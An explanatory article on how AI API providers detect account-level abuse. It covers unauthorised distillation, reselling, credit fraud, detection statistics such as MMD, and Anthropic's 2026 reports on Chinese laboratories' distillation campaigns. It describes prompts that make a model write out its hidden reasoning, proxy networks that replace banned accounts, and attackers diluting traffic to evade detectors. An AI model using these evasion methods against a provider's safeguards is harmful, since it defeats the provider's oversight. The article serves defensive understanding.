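# Account-level abuse detection for AI APIs, and why enforcement may be delayed

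## What account-level abuse detection is and what it looks for

Account-level abuse detection means judging a customer of an online service by their whole record of use rather than by each action separately. Companies that sell access to large AI models use it to find customers who copy the model, resell access to it, or break the rules on what they may ask of it. A banned customer learns that something gave the account away, so a provider sometimes has reason to delay a ban.

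*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of why checking single requests is not enough. A prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". An honest analyst might well type it, and a filter that read it alone would have no reason to stop it. But when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, Anthropic concludes that somebody is collecting the answers to train another model. The later copies are no more harmful than the first, so a provider has to examine requests together to see the repetition and coordination that reveal the attack.

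### What a provider can see

Traffic on this scale comes through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model on the provider's servers and receive the responses. Because the process is automated, one customer can send more requests in a day than a person could type in years.

The provider has the prompt and output of each request, unless the customer has a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the provider does not store them. It also has the time of the request, the IP address (the network address the request came from) and the account's payment method. When Anthropic investigated several operations against Claude, it found shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts, and it used IP addresses and request metadata (technical data sent with each request) to work out who was behind the operations.

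A provider can judge a single request, an account or a group of accounts. A request-level block stops a single request as it arrives, and it works when the request alone shows evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how an automatic filter for dangerous biology stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and escapes immunity.

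An account doesn't always represent a single user. Another grant application that Anthropic found, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one customer spent about an hour on the application. Any judgment about the account applied to all of them. With a group of accounts, the provider must first establish that they belong together. Accounts that someone uses in coordination for one purpose form a campaign.

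### The kinds of abuse

The number of requests an abuser needs, and the harm each one does, vary widely by type of abuse. Unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs against the provider's terms, takes a great many requests. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign against its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, and the operations that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 came to over 16 million exchanges. The harm comes from the total, and any single exchange makes no difference.

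Bulk automated collection, or scraping, looks much like distillation to the provider. Software requests outputs in quantity and stores them, whether or not anyone later trains a model on them. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian points to several datasets of Claude's reasoning that circulate openly with no clear source. The provider cannot see what happens to outputs after they leave its servers, so it often cannot tell a scraper from a distiller.

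Reselling access also produces a high volume of requests, but they are mixed because they depend on what the reseller's customers want. Most of them may be ordinary. The provider loses revenue and, more seriously, no longer knows who is using the model.

Free-credit and payment fraud happens at sign-up and billing, before the content of any prompt matters. Okta, a company that sells log-in and identity software, found over 105,000 automated attempts to register at one AI video service that offered free trials, from only 251 IP addresses, in the three years to July 2026. It also looked at a reseller called Poison Claude, whose operators openly explained that they pooled cloud accounts that came with bonus credit and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. A new account at Amazon's cloud service came with $100 of credit at the time. Stealing that amount is worth the trouble only to someone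 who can do it many times, and detectors can look for the repetition.

Use that breaks content rules usually involves fewer requests. Even a handful can do serious harm, so a detector that relies on high volume will catch the abuse too late. In one intrusion described in Anthropic's September report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Fraud is harder to classify by volume. The same report covers a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as human users, sending about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charging scheme behind it.

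### How distillation works, and why reasoning is the prize

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer picks an ability, assembles a large set of prompts that call for it, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. After discarding the bad answers, the developer trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers. The student predicts each answer piece by piece, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's wording more probable. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, so an ordinary customer can do this.

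Distillers can also use the teacher as a reward model, the part of a reinforcement-learning system that scores each attempt so that training can favour the better ones. In one campaign that Anthropic described, prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Other distillers have the teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on. A detector that looks only for streams of questions and answers would miss both uses.

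Distillers most want the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working through a task, before its final answer. The answer to a hard math problem may be a single number, and a student model learns little from that without the steps in the trace. Anthropic argues that training on traces also improves the student on subjects outside the harvested exchanges, because reasoning matters to nearly every task. According to its own research, a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or computer intrusion even when the training exchanges barely touched on either, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, so independent confirmation would be useful.

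Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API returns Claude's reasoning traces as encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back at the next turn so that Claude has the full context. Distillers try to make the model write out the hidden reasoning in plain text, and some have succeeded.

Distillation is not suspect in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) still recognises the technique as legitimate and useful. Interconnects' newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation "rather benign". It describes developers using many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter usage) to refine data they already have. The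 benefits are uneven, and are largest where a laboratory has no training pipeline of its own for the ability in question.

Whether distillation is unauthorised depends on a contract, so providers can't tell from a prompt. They have to rely on signs such as scale and concealment. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for copying what a model can do without permission, in secret and on an industrial scale. A student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers may breach the provider's terms without meeting that definition.

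The companies that accuse others of distilling their models have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). Computer Weekly also reports a $3 billion suit by music publishers against Anthropic and 12 copyright cases against OpenAI in New York. Anthropic argued in a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office that training is fair use because it analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts and does not stop anyone from selling the originals. A distiller could make a similar argument about Claude's outputs. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own practice differed, but had received no answer by publication.

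The two cases differ, though perhaps less than the companies would like, because a distiller who opens accounts under false names has accepted terms and broken them, whatever the law says about training. The counter-charge affects how much sympathy the providers deserve, but it doesn't settle whether a particular account holder has broken the contract. The facts of the campaigns are also disputed. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy has called the American charge "pure slander".

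### Routes to the model

The most direct way to use a model is through an account with its provider, which then holds the registration, the payment record and the traffic. Customers can also reach many of the same models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company then bills the customer, and each of the two firms holds part of the evidence. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer models from many providers through one interface. They are legitimate businesses, but NSA, CISA and FBI warn that they automatically obscure data about the user, which is useful to customers who want to hide what they are doing. The agencies also describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers.

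Chinese developers call unofficial resellers "transfer stations", and the research literature also uses the terms relays and shadow APIs. Qian explains that a server outside China accepts a developer's request, forwards it as if it had originated there, and passes the response back. The developer changes one address in the software's settings and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these services from the documented channels by whose credentials reach the provider and whether the route is public. A shadow API sells access on its own credentials in regions that the provider does not serve, and its operator does not disclose the route.

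Prices run 70–90% below the official ones. Qian reports that operators manage this by farming free credits, reselling unused quota, exploiting educational discounts and splitting one $200 subscription among several users. Some also buy accounts that criminals opened with stolen cards, though she could not establish how many. Operators may also make money from the traffic itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that a relay decrypts each request before sending it on, so its operator can read, store or alter everything that passes through. Qian found that the sale of logs of this traffic was widely claimed but unverified. Anthropic later reported that one laboratory's training data included transcripts bought from vendors of this kind.

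This kind of reseller is a proxy network that passes its customers' requests through many accounts it controls. The provider sees the proxy's IP address, not the user's. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests. Most of the people behind such traffic are probably not attackers. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists and working programmers among the customers, and Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which were accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Some of these customers do not get what they pay for. On a medical benchmark, a Gemini model scored about 84% through Google's own API but around 37% through the three resellers Zhang and colleagues tested.

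### From signal to reaction

Account-level abuse detection starts with signals, which are measurable features that help distinguish abuse from ordinary use, such as near-identical prompts or one payment card shared by forty accounts. The provider combines these signals into a score for how closely the activity of an account or group of accounts resembles abuse. A rule or a human reviewer then decides whether the score is high enough to act on.

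Two measures of wrongful flagging are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts, requests or time windows that the provider wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. A provider with a very low false positive rate can still have poor precision, because honest customers may so outnumber abusers that a tiny fraction of them makes up most of the flagged accounts. The unit of the false positive rate also matters, because a customer who sends thousands of requests a day has many more chances to be wrongly flagged if the rate is per request than if it is per account. In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a false positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards against distillation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but the report does not specify the unit.

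After making a decision, the provider may refuse a request, demand identity documents, ban the account or respond more mildly. It doesn't have to respond immediately, and days or weeks may pass first. The attacker then reacts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, for example, the operator quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool.

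## Signals from a single account

A provider learns about a customer in stages. At registration, it can see who is paying and which device they are using. Over the next few days, it sees how heavily the customer uses the model, and its filters begin to flag individual requests. Eventually it has enough prompts to compare them as a set with those of legitimate customers. The later evidence is usually better, but by then an abuser may already have most of what they wanted.

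### Sign-up data

*Real-time API abuse prevention for SaaS and AI platforms*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, recommends checking a new account before giving it any credit. The checks cover details such as the quality of the email address, the reputation of the IP address and a device fingerprint, which is a set of technical details that lets a service recognise the same machine again. Stripe sells fraud detection and gives no error rates for these signals, so the guide is better evidence of what firms check than of how well those checks work.

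Each signal can have an innocent explanation. People use throwaway email addresses to avoid marketing. Traffic from a data centre looks odd on a chat subscription, which people normally use from home or an office, but it is weak evidence of abuse on an API account because API customers often run their software in data centres.

Stripe also suggests measuring the time between sign-up and first action. Ordinary users tend to look around, while scripts either stop after registering or go straight for the free credit. Stripe calls this gap reliable across a cohort of new accounts, but it may not identify individual abusive accounts. Some abusers also leave new accounts idle until the early fraud checks have passed, so an account's age offers limited reassurance.

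The type of account is also a signal. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and it has tightened verification for all three. A provider could reasonably give such accounts a higher risk score from the start, though students and small firms would then face more suspicion than large companies.

Sign-up data describes whoever opened the account, but somebody else may be using it. In one set of intrusions that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's API keys, the secret codes that let its software use an AI model. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The registration and payment details would have belonged to the company that owned the key, so only a change in how the key was used could have revealed the theft.

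### The shape of use

The amount and timing of use can look suspicious before anyone reads a prompt. A business that builds on a model usually experiments for a while and sends more traffic once its product has customers. A distiller may already have its prompts prepared, and a reseller may have buyers waiting, so their accounts can run at the maximum from the first day.

Heavy use relative to price is a better signal of abuse on flat-fee subscriptions than on the API. A reseller who splits one subscription among several users profits by using up the whole allowance, because the monthly fee stays the same. API customers generally pay for each token, and heavy use may just mean that their product is popular.

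AppleInsider.ru's *За что на самом деле блокируют в Claude* relays theories from a Chinese forum about why Anthropic bans accounts. The forum's users believe that every account has a hidden trust score, which falls when someone buys the most expensive plan straight after registering or uses up a weekly allowance in a few hours, and rises as the account ages. AppleInsider.ru notes that these are users' observations and that Anthropic does not disclose its algorithms. The list plausibly describes a reseller who opens a new account on the top plan, uses up the week's quota in an evening and changes IP address every half hour. A keen programmer on a deadline would also match everything except the changing addresses.

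Such signals can overlap, and a score that treats them as independent will overstate the case against heavy users. Suppose resellers buy the top plan on the first day five times as often as honest customers do, and exhaust the weekly allowance four times as often. If the two habits were unrelated within each group, the combination would be twenty times as common among resellers. But an honest customer who buys the top plan probably expects to use it, so the second signal adds much less than a factor of four.

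### How content flags add up

A content classifier is a program, often a small model, that labels a request or an answer as suspicious or forbidden. Anthropic has built several to detect distillation, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. In one campaign, the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A maths teacher preparing worked solutions might ask for nearly the same thing, so a single flag is weak evidence. The Russian news report *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) cites a doctoral student in Hong Kong who says Anthropic cut off his sessions after he used Claude to manage a pipeline in which a different, open model wrote the training examples. Anthropic had not commented.

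Someone then has to decide what to do about the account based on scattered flags. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process in which investigators receive leads from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They review the activity to understand what the user was doing, identify who was behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. The document does not specify how many flags, or which kinds, bring an account to an investigator. Each rule a provider might use to decide this has a weakness.

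The simplest rule is to count flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand. A customer who sends 200 requests a month will get a false flag about once every five months, while one who sends 50,000 will get about 50 a month. A rule that bans accounts after five flags would therefore ban the honest heavy user in about three days. Dividing flags by requests fixes this, but it lets abusers lower their flag rate by adding harmless requests. A proxy network's ordinary customers already supply those requests. A better rule measures how far an account's flags exceed the number expected from the same volume of honest traffic.

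Even this comparison assumes that false flags occur at random, which they don't. A security researcher who studies malware may set off the same classifier all day, and the fiftieth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first because both have the same cause. Flags from unrelated classifiers, or a sudden run of flags on an account that had none before, are more informative.

A provider has to consider the severity of violations separately from their number. One request for help with a dangerous virus can justify an immediate review, whereas a hundred mild violations may only show that somebody is testing a chatbot's limits. The provider can weight each category and have the most serious ones trigger a review whatever the total. It now has less reason to judge severity by how expert the user seems. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation,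 because a lone hacktivist with stolen keys can run a campaign that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

No reviewer can read 50,000 conversations, but a provider can have a model summarise each flagged conversation and then summarise the summaries. The reviewer then starts with a page about what the account seems to be for. This could expose abuse that was not apparent from any single conversation, such as the dating-app network on Claude. However, a summary can omit a detail that would clear the user, such as a client's written permission for a simulated break-in, so the reviewer also needs the original text, at least for the requests that most affect the decision.

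### Early tests of a whole query stream

Distillation may produce no content violations, so a detector has to examine an account's prompts together. Researchers have studied this problem as model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it through its API.

*PRADA* (2018) proposed a way to detect extraction attacks on image classifiers. Each time a client sends an image, the detector measures its distance from the nearest stored image that the client sent earlier and that the model put in the same category. An ordinary client's distances should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time altered images in steps of a controlled size, so certain distances recurred. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which measures how well the rest fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm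 if the value is below a set threshold.

On a model that read handwritten digits, PRADA caught one well-known attack after 120 queries, only 20 after the attacker had switched from natural images to synthetic ones. But it could wrongly flag honest customers whose queries resembled one another. The researchers simulated a self-driving car that repeatedly photographs the same road sign as it approaches. The distances between its queries did not fit the expected curve, and a threshold strict enough to catch one of the attacks on the road-sign model raised many false alarms on the car.

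*D-ADD* (2025) identifies a more basic weakness in PRADA, which assumes that a malicious account mixes queries from clearly different distributions. Later attacks such as KnockoffNets send existing images from other collections, so PRADA's distances are similar for attackers and legitimate users.

SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, counts the pairs of near-copies among an account's queries. It measures similarity with an encoder, a model that turns each query into a list of numbers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that the encoder learns through adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult examples. On images, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

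Neither method carries over to text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied both in their original form to language model prompts. Both worked about as well as flagging accounts at random. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of legitimate users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate accounts and 15.0% of attackers.

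### Comparing a window of prompts with past traffic

Liu and colleagues instead propose testing whether the prompts in a window of traffic, taken as a group, differ from past legitimate prompts. The traffic may come from one account or several.

The detector first converts every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares the window with a batch of past traffic by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

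$$
\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,W)=\frac{\sum_{a\neq b}k(p_a,p_b)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{a\neq b}k(w_a,w_b)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{a,b}k(p_a,w_b)}{mn}
$$

Here P is a batch of m embeddings from past legitimate traffic, and W holds the n embeddings in the window under test. The kernel k turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The first term is the average similarity between two different prompts from past traffic, and the second is the same average within the window. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a past prompt and a prompt in the window.

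If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For example, if all three are 0.30, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. Suppose instead that the window contains many variations on one task. Its prompts resemble each other more, with an average of 0.50, and resemble past traffic less, with an average of 0.25. The result is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

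A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast the similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues base it on the median distance between legitimate prompts and average the results over four multiples of that value, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single bandwidth. They also compare each window with 20 batches of past traffic and average the scores.

The provider sets the threshold from legitimate traffic alone, so it needs no examples of attacks. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from past legitimate prompts, computes the MMD for each pair, and takes the value that 95% of them fall below. It then flags any window that scores higher. The measured false-positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% this threshold would suggest, probably because each window's score is a mean of 20 comparisons and varies less than the single comparisons behind the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used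 one comparison per window, the rate rose to 5.3%.

They tested the detector on 14 pairs of datasets, each with one set of prompts from a published extraction attack and one set of normal prompts. The attacks used medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or text derived from Wikipedia. The normal prompts included film reviews, news items, and medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For each pair, they set aside 80% of the normal prompts as past traffic and used the remaining 20% to measure false alarms. Each window held 1,500 prompts, which were all normal, all from an attack, or a mixture.

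The table gives average results for this detector and three others that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same test. The Mahalanobis method scores each prompt by its distance from the centre of legitimate traffic, adjusted for that traffic's spread, and averages the scores.

| Detector | Legitimate windows wrongly flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
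| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method catches more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flags about one in seven legitimate windows, which would be more than a team of reviewers could handle. MMD's low false positive rate makes it interesting for a provider with many honest customers.

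Its averages don't show how widely detection varied between attacks. At a 10% share, MMD detected at least 99% of windows for 12 of the 14 pairs. The two exceptions, at about 61% and 51%, both paired attack prompts derived from Wikipedia with normal questions that people had written about passages of text. At a 5% share, detection ranged from 4% for those two pairs to 100% for two others. A distiller whose prompts resemble the provider's ordinary traffic is much harder to find.

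Dilution helps the attacker so much because MMD squared measures the squared distance between the average positions of two groups. If attack prompts make up a tenth of the window, they move its average by a tenth of the full gap, and squaring that leaves a hundredth of the signal. At 5%, only one four-hundredth remains. The random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the window, so a detector needs about four times as many prompts each time the attack share halves. In the experiments, detection also improved with longer windows. On five of the pairs, it rose at a 5% attack share from 1.2% with 100 prompts to 74.4% with 1,500.

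Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose prompts to look more like legitimate traffic. On one pair, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but made no difference at 10% or above. It also reduced the copied model's accuracy from about 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined attacker might do better, for instance by paraphrasing prompts while keeping their value for training.

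### From test data to production traffic

The 0.3% false positive rate is per window, so an honest account that filled one window a day would set off about one false alarm a year. There is also reason to doubt that the rate would hold for real accounts.

In the experiment, the legitimate windows and the past traffic were random samples from the same dataset, but a real customer's traffic is not a random sample of all customers' traffic. A firm that uses a model to check insurance claims sends thousands of similar prompts, which may differ greatly from the provider's overall traffic, so the detector could flag the firm for being specialised. The template test raises the same worry, because the attack prompts were ordinary questions in a fixed wrapper, and honest developers routinely wrap their users' questions in fixed instructions.

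The provider could instead compare each account with its own history, which would make the insurance firm look normal. But a new account has no history, and if a distiller collected data from the first day, that activity would become the account's baseline. Shared baselines can be contaminated too. When Liu and colleagues made attack prompts 5% of the past traffic, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows and caught almost none of the windows that also contained 5% attack prompts. A provider that missed a large campaign may have trained its detector to classify that campaign as normal.

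The attacks also differ from current distillation. Several target BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, and none collects reasoning traces or uses the model as a grader. Liu and colleagues note that they did not cover multi-turn conversations, tool use or every language, and that ordinary traffic changes over time. But they used only the text of prompts, and a provider could add timing, payment data and classifier flags.

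Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had produced over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 700 per account, less than half a window. An account used only for distillation could still be easy to catch, because detection of undiluted attack traffic stayed close to 100% even with windows of 100 prompts. But an account that mixes in ordinary customers' requests could send too few prompts for the detector to work.

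Results from live services are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, the new safeguards also restrict access to Claude's reasoning, so we can't infer from this reduction what share of abusive accounts the detectors found.

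### Data retention

A detector that looks for patterns over time can only use what the provider has kept. Suppose a provider deletes prompts after 30 days and a distiller sends 40 a day through one account. The provider never holds more than 1,200 of them, which is too few for a 1,500-prompt window, however long the account stays open. If the provider keeps a content flag after deleting the conversation that caused it, the flag can still be counted, but nobody can check whether it was right.

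Under a zero-retention contract, the provider can still run a classifier while it handles a request and refuse to answer, but judging an account by its content requires keeping some data after the request ends. A provider could store just the classifier's score, or keep a running average of the embeddings and discard each prompt. An approximate version of the MMD test needs little more than that average. However, the contract may not allow the provider to keep it, since an embedding carries information about what the customer wrote, and a customer who paid for zero retention may reasonably object.

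Even if the contract does allow it, the provider gets a number it can't explain. An investigator could see that an account's traffic had moved away from the norm but couldn't read any prompts to find out why. The remaining evidence would be whatever the contract lets the provider keep of the payment record, volume and timing. A provider can reduce the risk by vetting customers before offering them such terms, but it would then be relying on sign-up data again.

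Longer retention would improve detection but expose honest customers to more surveillance and worse consequences if the data leaks. Liu and colleagues warn that traffic monitoring raises privacy concerns unless the provider limits what it collects, who can see it and how long it is kept. They also recommend human review before enforcement, but a reviewer can do little without stored text.

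## Linking many accounts into one campaign

A limit on each account does little against somebody who can open more accounts. A distiller who wants a million answers a day needs 1,000 accounts if the provider allows each one 1,000 requests a day. Cutting the limit to 100 raises that to 10,000 accounts, but it also restricts every honest business that needs more than 100 answers a day. The distiller only has to pay for the extra accounts, and a proxy network may already have them.

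Scores that rise with an account's activity can also miss a campaign spread across many accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of five or six requests per account per day, which many ordinary users exceed. No single account's volume would look unusual, so a provider has to discover that the accounts are connected.

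### What coordinated accounts share

Payment details are the most obvious link, since few strangers use the same card. But a company may pay for dozens of its employees' accounts, and someone running a campaign can use a different virtual card for each account. Network addresses are weaker evidence because a university or mobile carrier can put thousands of people behind one address.

Request metadata can be more revealing. It may include the name and version of the software that sent the request. Anthropic does not disclose which fields it compares.

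Timing helps link accounts when one program distributes work among them. Their traffic may start and stop together, and when the provider bans one account, others may take over its load. The provider first has to correct for the ordinary daily cycle, or it may wrongly link unrelated offices in the same time zone.

Accounts may also wrap their prompts in the same template. A shared template is good evidence of a link only if it is rare, because a popular coding tool sends identical instructions for thousands of unrelated users.

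A provider that keeps a record of past bans can also recognise an operator who returns with new accounts. Anthropic, for example, traced the log-ins of the reseller account behind the smallpox-family grant application to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

A single coincidence is rarely enough to link two accounts. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs to compare. If an unusual setting matches in one in a million unrelated pairs, linking accounts by that setting alone produces about 5,000 false links. Requiring a second coincidence of the same rarity reduces the expected number to 0.005, but only if the two coincidences are independent. Among honest customers they often aren't, because colleagues share an office network, a company card and working hours.

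Links also form chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a university network with C, a program that merges everything connected will put A and C in one group even though they have nothing in common. It is safer to add an account only when it shares features with several accounts already in the group.

Correctly linked accounts may still belong to more than one campaign, because a proxy network serves many customers. Anthropic says some of the accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used to reach Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Payment and network data may identify only the reseller, in which case the provider has to tell customers apart by their requests. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy traffic to a particular organisation, instead of banning accounts individually, so that it can act against the whole operation.

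### The February 2026 cases

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three campaigns, one each by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. It attributed each campaign to the laboratory named "with high confidence". The figures and attributions are Anthropic's own.

The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges, and its accounts were linked by the most conventional evidence. They had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work across machines or accounts to get more done and avoid failures. It then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

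Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic counted over 3.4 million exchanges from hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000 accounts, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, about five times the average across all three campaigns. In this campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

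MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, or about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product plans. It found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits a group of centrally managed accounts, but it would be weak evidence on its own because many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model.

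Labs outside Anthropic's service area reached Claude through resellers that use what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". These are networks of accounts that spread traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. When a provider bans an account, a new one replaces it. Banning accounts one at a time in a network of more than 20,000 may only keep the operator busy opening new ones.

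### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September report covers further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, it reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The whole campaign used more accounts than that, since the first of its two main pools contained nearly 5,000.

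Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this shared prompt let it attribute the activity to one coordinated effort. The accounts in the first pool used residential network addresses, disposable emails and virtual cards, so links based on network, email or payment details would have been weak. The prompt was a more dependable link than anything the operator could vary freely, because the extraction required it in every request.

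Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of how thinly four operations spread their work across accounts. The last column comes from simple division, on the assumption that every account was active throughout.

| Operation | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, cleaning extracted reasoning, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
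| Xiaomi, 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A volume limit might catch the Alibaba and Zhipu accounts but would be useless against Moonshot's relay. Anthropic says that Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, while Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them the answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The prompts were therefore real people's questions, unlike those in an ordinary distillation campaign. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The relay produced only a fraction of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot from May to July.

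DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected customers who used its models through coding tools, and Anthropic attributed to it over 12.1 million exchanges from a 14-day period in July. Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions and replayed them through Claude. Most of that traffic began when a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending, and Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

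Sometimes there may be no account to link to the laboratory. SenseTime, for example, bought logged exchanges from outside vendors. A provider that linked every account behind those logs would find the vendors' sources, but not SenseTime. MiniMax, by contrast, set up its own reselling service through a shell company, according to Anthropic. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to harvest exchanges with American models, because it offered no Chinese ones.

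Account totals for a campaign depend heavily on when and how they are counted. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic, in a June 10 letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. For the total to reach the later figure of 151 million exchanges by the end of July, traffic would have had to average about 2.2 million a day over the remaining eight weeks, up from 640,000 in the period the letter covered. That is possible, since traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter, and the two sets of figures don't show which happened.

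### Replies and outside evidence

The companies have said little. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment on the February accusations, but its report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (John Liu, 2026), includes no reply from any of them. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

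Anthropic has not published the metadata behind its attributions, so outsiders cannot check them. It also supports American export controls on advanced chips and used the February cases to argue for them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the sceptical reaction. When it was published, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the three firms, and a court case would have been one way to test the evidence.

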